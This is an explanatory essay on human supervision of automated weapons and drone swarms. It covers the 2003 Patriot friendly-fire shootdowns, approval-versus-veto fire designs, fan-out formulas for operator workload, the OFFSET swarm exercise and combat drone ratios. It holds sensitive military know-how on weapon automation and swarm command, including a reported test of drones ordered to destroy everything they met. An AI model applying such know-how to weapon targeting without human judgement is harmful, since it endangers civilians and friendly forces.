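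### Why watching is hard

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed things late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report occasional double steps. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more of them. Hawley and colleagues cite later research which found that even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but a person can write down a reading without thinking about what it means.

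A supervisor needs situation awareness as well as attention. This means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Someone who has followed an aircraft for ten minutes may know that it came from a friendly base and is about to turn for home, but a supervisor who looks up when an alarm sounds sees the same symbol without knowing that history. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates that, in a highly automated system where the operator steps in only for exceptions, delays from lost situation awareness reduce the number of drones one person can handle by 36 per cent, compared with a model that leaves out waiting times.

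The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then keep the person to check the machine's work. The person has to know what correct behaviour looks like, and people mostly learn that by doing the task. The first supervisors of an automated system have usually done the job by hand, but Bainbridge asked where their successors would get the skill.

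Bainbridge also noticed that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a drone's engine is slowly failing, the autopilot adds throttle and the drone keeps flying level. The operator sees nothing unusual until there is no throttle left to add, and then has to take over an aircraft that is already in serious trouble. She therefore wanted automatic systems to signal clearly that they were approaching failure.

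A rare failure is the hardest case because the supervisor is out of practice, has probably stopped expecting it, and may get little warning. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Manzey and others in which software helped people diagnose faults in a simulated system. The software improved their performance overall, but about half of them followed it when its diagnosis was wrong. At the highest level of automation, people also did worse when they had to return to manual control.

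Hawley and colleagues also cite a finding that the more reliable automation is, the more harm it does when it fails. More reliable automation can still be safer overall. If a computer misclassifies one in 100 of 10,000 tracks, it makes 100 mistakes, and a crew that sees mistakes every day might catch 80, leaving 20. A computer that misclassifies one in 10,000 makes one mistake, and if the crew has only a 20 per cent chance of catching it, 0.8 mistakes remain on average. In this example the better computer is 25 times safer, but nearly all of that safety comes from the computer, and it would be unwise to rely on the crew for much more.

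### Patriot before the war

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who ran the US Army's air defence centre, asked researchers about the Patriot missile system, which had shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq the year before. He described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question went to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and had warned about its automatic mode in a 1992 paper.

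In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer ranks the threats and an operator authorises each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, reports that engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft that it could mistake for missiles. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence the computer's decisions.

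The Army originally told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army considered the results a triumph, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews. By 2003, the culture was one of "trusting the system without question", according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

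Patriot was used in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air defence role, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights in 30 days. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the allies took control of the air early in the war, so crews expecting many missiles were looking at a sky full of friendly planes.

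The two shoot-downs made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, which is a very high error rate. Measured against all flights, the rate sounds low, at about one in every 20,500. But to bring the chance of even one such accident below 10 per cent in a campaign of that size, the rate would have to be about one in 400,000 flights.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shoot-down. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. Its flight path met the Patriot computer's overly broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification challenge, got no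 reply and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

The unanswered challenge gave the crew almost no independent evidence, because the computer already treated a missing reply as part of the evidence for a missile. According to the inquiry, the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture.

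According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to act, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. The difference matters a lot because someone could have radioed the neighbouring battery in a minute, while a ten-second limit would have made the crew's veto about as useful as the one on the Phalanx.

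Sources also differ on the operating mode. The Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic", but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. That fits the British statement that the crew launched the missile. If the Tornado shootdown was one of those incidents, it happened with a human in the loop.

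This crew noticed the track and responded to it, so Vane's complaint of a "lack of vigilance" doesn't describe them very well. They had little evidence that could have contradicted the symbol, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, and listed those rules among the causes.

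### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. Hawley reports that they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which agreed that it was one. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the other operators more confident, but the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the missile track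 to electromagnetic interference.

The Post reports that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. But in Hawley's account, the centre's tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the crews prepare to fire. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile but found an F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

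While the launchers were on standby, they could not fire unless a person acted, which resembles level 5. The order to return them to ready was meant to tighten human control, but it moved the system to level 6 and removed the last barrier to firing. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

The remaining option was to abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board thought the director had enough information to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they were shooting at an aircraft. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

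Other crews also saw false missiles. In a CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database, the journalist Robert Riggs describes being in a command post where everyone was staring at the screens when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came from the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot and withdrew the system's permission to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot could now engage only with specific authorisation. Hawley thinks this in effect took it out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get an answer, though luckily no more came.

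The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, repairs to the encrypted identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British wanted every aircraft to test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The cockpit warning may be the best of these fixes, because procedures already existed for flying home with a failed transponder, but the Tornado's crew could use them only if they knew it had failed. The crew also had far longer to deal with the problem than the people at the battery did.

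Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army replaced the standby trick with Weapon Safe, a feature that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. After concluding that two people in a van were no longer enough, the Army also tried a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. Trainers began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, though Hawley thinks the training is still too short.

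Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents, and conditions that lead to them such as dropped tracks, were still far too common in the field test of the new software and command post. The test crews were poorly prepared, so the result doesn't rule out that the design would help a good crew. Ten years later, he wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events didn't go as planned.

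### The Army and the Navy

Patriot and Aegis can both fire automatically or let a person decide each shot. Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown use them to study how much an organisation's habits affect how its people use similar machines.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and investigators criticised the training for its "rote drills". The Navy favoured human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the identification equipment might well be faulty.

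That manual is weaker evidence of a sceptical culture than it first appears, because it also requires sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the correct reply. An Aegis crew that applied this rule to the Tornado would have reached the same conclusion as the Patriot crew.

Two services chose different practices for similar functions, so the technology alone doesn't determine how people use it. But the comparison can't establish that the Navy's practice is safer. The Georgetown study itself includes the USS Vincennes shoot-down. In December 2024, a month after the study came out, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg hit a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both aviators ejected safely.

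There are also far too few accidents to compare. If Aegis ships had Patriot's 2003 error rate and watched 20,500 friendly flights, they would shoot down one on average, but there would be a 37 per cent chance of none, so a clean record over that many flights would prove very little. The systems also do different work, since Patriot crews in Iraq were there mainly to defend against ballistic missiles, which leave the least time for human judgement.

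Jeffrey Ding offers a rival explanation in *Machine Failing* (2024), which covers both Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shoot-downs. He blames the way militaries buy and develop software, especially the distance between its developers and users. His clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system lost precision after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. It isn't clear that a more sceptical crew would have helped, because the fault was in a calculation that nobody was watching.

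### Approval or veto

Engineers call it "management by consent" when a person must approve each action, and "management by exception" when the system acts unless a person objects. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published an experiment that compared both with manual control. Twelve people directed one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. The computer was always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for others, but none of them knew which kind they had. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception.

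This conflicts with the experiment on robots and pedestrians in the last section, in which operators with a veto did better overall. Twelve people is a small sample, and the tasks were different, so it would be rash to conclude that either approach is better. Requiring approval keeps people involved, which should help them spot errors, but each request also interrupts them and gives them a chance to second-guess good advice.

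For weapons, the better choice depends heavily on what happens when nobody responds in time. Let *e* be the share of the computer's proposed shots that are wrong, *F* the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of missing a real target. Assume that operators are right whenever they do respond, and fail to respond equally often under either design. With approval, each silence loses a correct shot with probability 1 − *e*. With a veto, each silence lets through a wrong one with probability *e*. Approval is then the better design if:

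*F*/*M* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

If one proposal in ten is wrong, requiring approval is better than relying on a veto when a wrong shot is more than nine times as bad as a missed target. Patriot was wrong in two of 11 cases in 2003, which lowers the threshold to 4.5. Two airmen died in the Tornado, and a ballistic missile that lands on a crowded camp can kill many more than nine people, so even with that record the veto is justifiable for ballistic missiles. It is much harder to justify for a supposed anti-radiation missile, which mainly threatens the battery's own radar and crew. But the formula makes both designs look better than they are, because it assumes that crews who respond are right, and the crews of 2003 responded wrongly.

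### What might help

**Alerts** shorten the first step, noticing, but they can lengthen the second, understanding what is wrong. The Georgetown study recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. So many warnings followed that the pilots had great difficulty working out that the aircraft had stalled. People can also ignore alerts. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the driver was watching a film and had disregarded several. An alert seems most useful when it reaches someone who still has time to act and knows what to do, such as a pilot whose transponder has just failed.

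**Explanations** help with understanding. In the earlier convoy simulations, short explanations reduced misuse of the software. In an experiment by Stubbs and others that Chen and colleagues describe, people directed simulated exploration robots with or without a software assistant, which helped them plan and also supervised the less capable robots. Those with the assistant performed better and understood more accurately what the robots could do. But the assistant did much more than explain, so the improvement can't be attributed to explanation alone. A list of the evidence behind the missile symbol might have shown the Patriot crew that the missing reply was already part of that evidence.

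**Adaptive automation** can keep supervisors in practice. In the experiment by Parasuraman and others mentioned earlier, people in a simulated cockpit watched an automated system for faults. Some of them did the task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the session, and afterwards they caught more of the automation's failures. An air defence crew could do something similar by identifying aircraft themselves during quiet hours, though they couldn't practise on a real incoming missile. The experiment didn't test the risk that people will lose track of who is doing what each time the division of work changes, which is how the F/A-18 was shot down.

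**Safe pauses** give the supervisor more time. Examples include Weapon Safe and having a drone circle when its operator is unsure. The evidence for pauses comes mostly from arithmetic, since the Army has published little about how well Weapon Safe works, but the British finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado also supports them. A pause is safe only if waiting does little harm, and a battery under attack may be destroyed while it waits.

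### When stepping in does harm

The best argument against a larger human role in missile defence is that the automatic mode did its main job in 2003. Patriot fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles hurt anyone or damaged anything. Central Command said that Patriot did not fire at six others because of where they were expected to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. This is a good record, although the test was not the hardest possible, because the missiles were fairly slow and didn't break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

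People would also struggle to keep up with a bigger attack. If twelve missiles arrive within a minute and an operator takes ten seconds to approve each shot, six get no response. Hawley criticizes Patriot but still wants a high level of automation for this case. He warns that supervisors who trust a system too little can be as dangerous as those who trust it too much.

Even a supervisor with good judgement can do net harm. Suppose 5 out of 100 automatic engagements are mistakes. A supervisor who stops 4 of the 5, but also wrongly stops 10 per cent of the other 95, prevents 4 bad shots and 9.5 good ones. That may well do more harm than good if the good shots are at ballistic missiles, but it is probably worthwhile if they are at aircraft that fighters could chase instead.

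A compromise that kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles and required approval for everything else would not have saved the F/A-18, which was shot down because the computer reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Such a rule works only if the system classifies the target correctly. It would, however, have made the crew's decision to fire on the Tornado more deliberate. A different kind of sensor could have helped the F/A-18, such as an infrared satellite, which detects the hot exhaust of a real launch and would not report a false one because of radar interference. That evidence would have had to reach the battery within seconds, and the Defense Science Board found that the links for sharing and matching tracks between systems were "simply not there".

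## How many machines one person can direct

The Patriot crews of 2003 had trouble supervising a single system. Armed forces nevertheless want one person to supervise many machines, because drones are getting cheaper but trained operators are not. The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long each can operate alone, and how much of the supervisor's time it takes up when it can't.

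### Fan-out

Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to sort out a problem or give the machine something new to do. Suppose a drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs another instruction, and giving the instruction takes 15 seconds. While the drone searches, the operator has time to instruct four others, and gets back to it just as it runs out of things to do. The operator can therefore keep five drones working. This number is the fan-out, and Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit the measure to the researchers Olsen and Goodrich:

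fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Five is a best case, because the formula assumes that the drones are alike, that they need help in turn and that every interaction takes the same time. It also assumes that the operator has no other work and can switch between drones instantly. With five drones, the operator is busy for the whole of each 75-second cycle.

Real operators need time to remember what a drone was doing, and drones have to wait while the operator helps another one. The capacity model mentioned in the last section, which put the cost of lost situation awareness at 36 per cent, allows for this by adding waiting time:

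fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the number of drones one operator can direct falls from 5 to 60/30 + 1 = 3. This is exact if the operator spends those 15 seconds working out what the drone has been doing, because each drone then takes up 30 seconds of the operator's time. If the drone is waiting in a queue instead, the operator loses no time and could still serve five drones, but each would sit idle for part of every cycle. The formula lowers the number for that idle time too.

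The wait can be longer than fifteen seconds. If the five drones need help at random moments instead of in turn, and the interactions vary randomly in length, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 19 seconds. With three drones, the average is about 7 seconds.

### When several machines need help at once

Even random timing is optimistic, because it assumes that the drones' problems are independent. A gust of wind, a jammer or a software bug can affect the whole group. If all five drones need help at the same moment, the last one waits 60 seconds, during which it flies 1.7 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour.

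Emergencies also tend to take longer than routine instructions. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality system for directing inspection drones, people needed about 33 seconds to handle a collision warning or the loss of satellite positioning manually. The designers allowed another 5 seconds for regaining awareness of the situation. At 38 seconds per drone, if five need help at once, the last waits about two and a half minutes, and if ten do, the last waits nearly six.

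*FleetScape* still found fan-out useful for choosing which fleet sizes to test. Each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds, so one person could have handled about seven if every interaction had been a 38-second takeover. The study chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 using an average over several kinds of interaction. This seems the right use of the formula, as a first guess to check with real operators.

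A low average workload can be misleading for the same reason. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from trials with one laboratory robot at a time, that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for between 8.5 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages put no limit on how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait. It proposes pausing the robot that needs help while the others carry on. A robot arm on a bench or a quadcopter with enough battery can pause safely, but a missile can't.

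### What experiments have measured

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early studies by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots to search an area. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though Olsen and Wood thought the number depended heavily on the task. Taranta and colleagues cite later work in which an operator could command between eight and twelve robots.

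Better software on each robot helps, though perhaps less than one might expect. For a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) estimates that one person could manage 2.30 robots that could plan, or 1.66 that couldn't. This number, called fan-out, is one divided by the share of a person's time that a robot takes up, which was about 43 per cent for the planning robot and 60 per cent for the other. The estimates don't come from a test with two or three robots.

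In a study published in 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles already in flight. The missiles flew themselves, but when an urgent target appeared, the operator had to choose a missile and redirect it while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness.

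Cummings and Guerlain also found that performance dropped once operators were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The drones above each take up a fifth of the operator's time, so this limit reduces the number one person can direct from 5 to 3.5. Allowing for waiting gave nearly the same answer. A planner who has only the simple formula could reasonably multiply its result by 0.7.

Some of the machines a person is responsible for may be inactive. *From One to Many* (2024) varied how many robots in a swarm were active while a person worked with them. People found the task harder as more robots became active, particularly in longer sessions. A claim that somebody "controlled 100 drones" should therefore include how many were active at the time.

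### Plays, groups and software that allocates tasks

If an operator has to instruct each machine separately, the work grows in proportion to the number of machines, and it can grow faster if the machines have to coordinate. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, two vehicles push the corners of a box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. To direct a hundred machines, the operator needs commands that take about the same effort however many machines carry them out.

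One way to direct many machines is to call a play, a named manoeuvre that software is already programmed to carry out. The term comes from American football, in which a quarterback picks a play from the team's playbook and adjusts it to the weather and the other team. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a system in which the operator can order the survey of a building. Four drones with forward-facing cameras inspect the walls, and a fifth with a downward-facing camera inspects the roof. The operator doesn't have to choose the drones, because the software picks the nearest free ones with the right cameras, and each drone plans its own route.

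Suppose preparing any command takes 30 seconds and a drone can then work alone for ten minutes. An operator who commands drones one at a time can keep 600/30 + 1 = 21 of them working. If each command directs a group of five, the operator can keep 21 groups working, or 105 drones. Grouping reduces the operator's time per drone from 30 seconds to six for each command, without making the drones more capable.

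The operator can also give a group a goal and let software divide up the work, or prepare a sequence of commands in advance. At the start of one exercise, an operator using Taranta and colleagues' system chained several commands with timers. Three winged drones began a scan immediately, quadcopters began scanning three areas a minute later, and ground vehicles set off after another minute. The operator sent out every available vehicle with nine commands, sketching 14 lines, points and areas on a map.

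Delegating to software can make failures harder to handle. If a drone drops out of a survey, the software may send another, but after enough failures the operator has to rethink a plan whose drones and routes the software chose. A central program is also a single point of failure for all the machines. Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that if their tactics program fails, nobody can command the swarm.

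A US military test bed called IMPACT let operators delegate some of their own work to software. The operator could call plays for a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and a task manager listed the jobs waiting for the person and for the software. When someone typed a request into the chat window, such as a request to check a stretch of the perimeter, the software could turn it into a task and open the displays the operator would need. The operator used "working agreements" to decide in advance which tasks the software would take on and when, and could also hand tasks over or take them back.

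The list could save time after an interruption, since the operator didn't have to remember what was left to do. But the program could misread a message, so operators kept access to the original chat. When its designers described it in 2016, they had not decided how to rank tasks. The default was first come, first served, so an emergency behind four 15-second jobs would wait a minute. The designers expected the task manager to improve performance but had not yet tested this.

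NATO's research group HFM-170 collected national demonstrations of interfaces for supervising several uncrewed systems, including some built on delegation. Such demonstrations can show that a trained person is able to give the commands and follow what happens. To find where performance starts to fall, researchers must compare fleets of different sizes, as Cummings and Guerlain did.

### More than 100 vehicles in a mock town

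The largest numbers come from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. Two teams, one led by Raytheon BBN and the other by Northrop Grumman, sent in swarms of small commercial drones and ground robots to gather intelligence and find important targets.

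Raytheon's team had 183 vehicles, which a "swarm commander" directed through a virtual-reality headset. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" The study mainly measured the commander's workload. An algorithm estimated this from body sensors and background noise, except for the visual part, which came from a model. It classified the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour in 17 hours at one estimate every five seconds.

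Julie Adams, who led the study, said in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that more than 100 vehicles were out at once and that the half hour of overload came in stretches of three to five minutes, typically in stressful conditions. On one such day, winds were 29 miles per hour, stronger than the team had ever flown in. Workload also rose while the commander prepared a play and dropped after the vehicles received it. A commander may therefore be overloaded for several minutes just when many vehicles are in trouble.

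The study had only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The algorithm that estimated workload was trained on data from people doing a different, simulated task. The commanders did complete their missions in difficult conditions, which is good evidence that experts can direct a swarm of this size, but much weaker evidence that a soldier with a few weeks' training could.

Northrop Grumman's team reached a higher number, with one operator controlling 174 vehicles at once by the end of the event, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But Taranta and colleagues report that navigation and sensor errors kept the ground robots from entering buildings, so the team mostly took part in the opening surveillance phase. Faulty hardware and gaps in the automation sometimes left the operator with no useful task to give vehicles, so they sat idle. Idle vehicles need little attention, which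 makes a high ratio of vehicles to operators easier to reach.

Vehicles in a crowded swarm also get in each other's way. Brown and Adams explain that satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the Raytheon team kept its vehicles five metres apart at launch. A drone whose path was blocked had to hover while it planned another, draining a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. They cite research in which adding robots to a swarm raised its total output at first but eventually reduced it, and once output starts to fall, a more capable operator wouldn't help.

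The operator always had help. In the Northrop Grumman team, a commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer monitored the network and the health of the vehicles, a network specialist assisted, and a field officer ran the launch area with eight or nine support staff. Counting all 13 or 14 people, the ratio was about 13 vehicles per person. Raytheon's team needed people to change batteries, and at one point someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to "revive" drones that had been knocked out in the scenario.

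### Bombers, mixed fleets and wingmen

In combat, the reported numbers are much smaller. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones at night, uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, published in August 2026. A target may be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes away. Previously, a mass raid needed one pilot per drone, and each pilot spent most of the time on the journey. Now the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike.

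If each bomber flies itself for 50 minutes there and back and needs the pilot for five minutes at the target, fan-out is 50/5 + 1 = 11, which suggests why five is feasible. The bombers can't all arrive together, because the fifth would have to circle near enemy guns for 20 minutes while the pilot dealt with the others. Staggering the arrivals by five minutes avoids this but gives the defenders longer to prepare for the later bombers. The report gives no figures for losses or hits, so it isn't clear how a raid with one pilot compares with a raid with five.

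The Ukrainian company Swarmer has also used smaller swarms in combat than it says it has tested. *Stronger together* reports that its first success in combat involved one operator, one scout drone and two bombers. The operator found the target with the scout, and the bombers then attacked it automatically. The company says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones.

Automation doesn't always reduce the number of people needed. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, which flies drones, warned in the Euromaidan Press article that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people.

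The Pentagon wants software that would let one operator task a mixed fleet of vehicles across several domains, such as air and sea. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carries its 19 November announcement about the programme, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which began in January with a challenge to industry. The announcement did not specify how many vehicles each operator would direct, and the Pentagon had not yet published the results of the challenge. TWZ's *U.S. Military's LUCAS Kamikaze Drone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* (2026) reported plans for a separate autumn demonstration in which one operator would direct a swarm of attack drones.

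Companies make similar claims. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. Defence Blog describes a British Army trial in which one person directed four drones from a tablet, giving each its task by hand. This is more modest than a swarm, but Defence Blog at least explains what the operator did.

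Uncrewed wingmen are a harder case because their supervisor is also flying a fighter. The US Air Force envisions drones that accompany crewed jets, carry extra missiles, jam radars and enter areas too dangerous for pilots. Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026) says one pilot "could command an entire formation". The evidence so far is more limited. *Air Force's Drone Wingman Takes Flight with Autonodyne Software*, a BriefGlance article that promotes the software's maker, describes a link between an F-22 fighter and one MQ-20 drone.

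If flying the jet and watching for threats takes 60 per cent of a pilot's attention, and each wingman takes 20 per cent, the pilot can direct at most two wingmen. In a dogfight, flying and watching for threats could easily take all of the pilot's attention, and the wingmen would have to manage by themselves when the pilot most needs them.

| System | Machines per operator | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
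| Northrop Grumman team, OFFSET | 174 | Field exercise with expert operators |
| Raytheon team, OFFSET | More than 100 | Field exercise with expert operators |
| Lasar's Group | Up to 5 | Reported combat use |
| Swarmer | 3 | Reported combat use |
| Swarmer | Up to 25 | Company's claim about tests |
| British Army tablet | 4 | Army trial |
| F-22 and MQ-20 | 1 | Demonstration, from a promotional account |
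| Aeronautics | "Multiple" | Company's claim about a demonstration |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Not published | Programme in development |

### Moving machines and judging targets

The drop from 174 to 5 probably has several causes, including enemy fire and the greater value of each drone. Another is that the OFFSET operators hardly had to judge targets. DARPA had placed 1,901 printed square codes around the town to stand for enemies, civilians, bombs and useful information. When a vehicle's camera read a code, the software looked up what it meant. The codes had an inner part that showed whether a person was hostile, friendly or harmless. This was a reasonable way to test a swarm's movements safely, but a real town has no such codes to identify people.

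One command can move any number of drones, but a person has to judge each doubtful object separately, and more drones find more objects. In one OFFSET run, 100 vehicles detected about 600 codes in the first 20 minutes. If one in ten of these had been a possible target in a real town, and each had taken a person one minute to examine, the checks would have taken an hour of work, enough to occupy three people for the full 20 minutes. At ten minutes per check, they would have needed 30 people.

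The number of drones whose finds one person can check is:

drones per reviewer = 60 / (doubtful objects per drone per hour × minutes per check)

If each drone finds two objects an hour that a person must check, and each check takes three minutes, one reviewer can keep up with 10 drones. At 20 seconds per check, the same reviewer can keep up with 90, but only by looking less carefully. A high ratio of armed drones to reviewers could therefore be a sign of good software or of hasty checking, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which.

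A person with 100 drones also can't watch 100 video feeds. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) points out that operators see information that software has already filtered, merged, scored and ranked. A good summary is usually an advantage when moving drones around. OFFSET's commanders worked with small icons for each vehicle's battery, link and task, and would have gained little from more detail. When an operator is judging a target, however, the software may have left out a sign that civilians are nearby, such as a child's bicycle beside a lorry.

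Some ways of raising the number of machines per person are legitimate. If the target is a bunker that analysts examined the day before, the pilot of five bombers mainly has to confirm that each bomber has found the right place. Swarmer's operator could make one judgement for two bombers because both attacked the same target. An army can also have one person move the drones while several others check what the drones find, but it should then count those others in the ratio of people to machines.

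The other way for one person to direct more machines is to leave out the judgement about each target. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a drone maker's account of a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. One order was enough to direct all ten drones, and it would have been enough for a thousand.

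When a person must approve each attack, the requests may arrive together, even if getting the drones into position was easy. A fighter pilot might send four drone wingmen ahead with one command and receive four requests to fire within a few seconds. If each decision takes 15 seconds, the fourth wingman waits about 45 seconds before the pilot considers its request, and a jet flying at 300 metres per second covers about 13.5 kilometres in that time.

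## Training and tuning the machine

Better recognition software would leave fewer doubtful objects for people to check, so one reviewer could keep up with more drones. People improve this software mostly by giving it examples and correcting its mistakes, which is different work from adjusting an older weapon's settings.

### From settings to examples

Hawley and colleagues present Sheridan's list of the supervisor's functions, in which teaching the computer means changing its mode of operation, resetting its parameters or modifying its software. An engineer could tighten Patriot's overly broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile this way. If the criteria include a minimum speed, the engineer can raise it, and anyone who reads the new rule can work out which aircraft it would now exclude.

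Nobody can write an explicit rule for recognising a missile launcher in drone images, because the same launcher may look like a green box, a white box or a patch of shadow. Engineers instead train a neural network on thousands of pictures in which people have labelled the launchers. The network contains millions of adjustable numbers, and training shifts them a little at a time in whichever direction brings its answers closer to the labels. To change how the network behaves, engineers usually change the examples and train it again. They can't look up a single number that stands for "launcher", so they have to test the network to find out what the change did.

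### One detector, from footage to retraining

Suppose an army wants software that finds launchers in drone video. Drone crews supply the footage, and an engineer picks still frames, spaced apart because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Labellers, who may be military analysts or a contractor's staff, draw a box around each vehicle and give it a class, such as "launcher" or "civilian lorry". Senior analysts write the labelling guide and settle doubtful cases.

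The engineers train the network on some of the pictures and keep the rest for testing. If they divide the pictures at random, some from the same flight end up in both groups, and the network can score well by recognising a particular field. A harder and fairer test uses regions, seasons and camera angles that were absent from the training pictures. A separate test authority should hold the test pictures, because engineers who repeatedly check their work against the same test will gradually fit the software to it.

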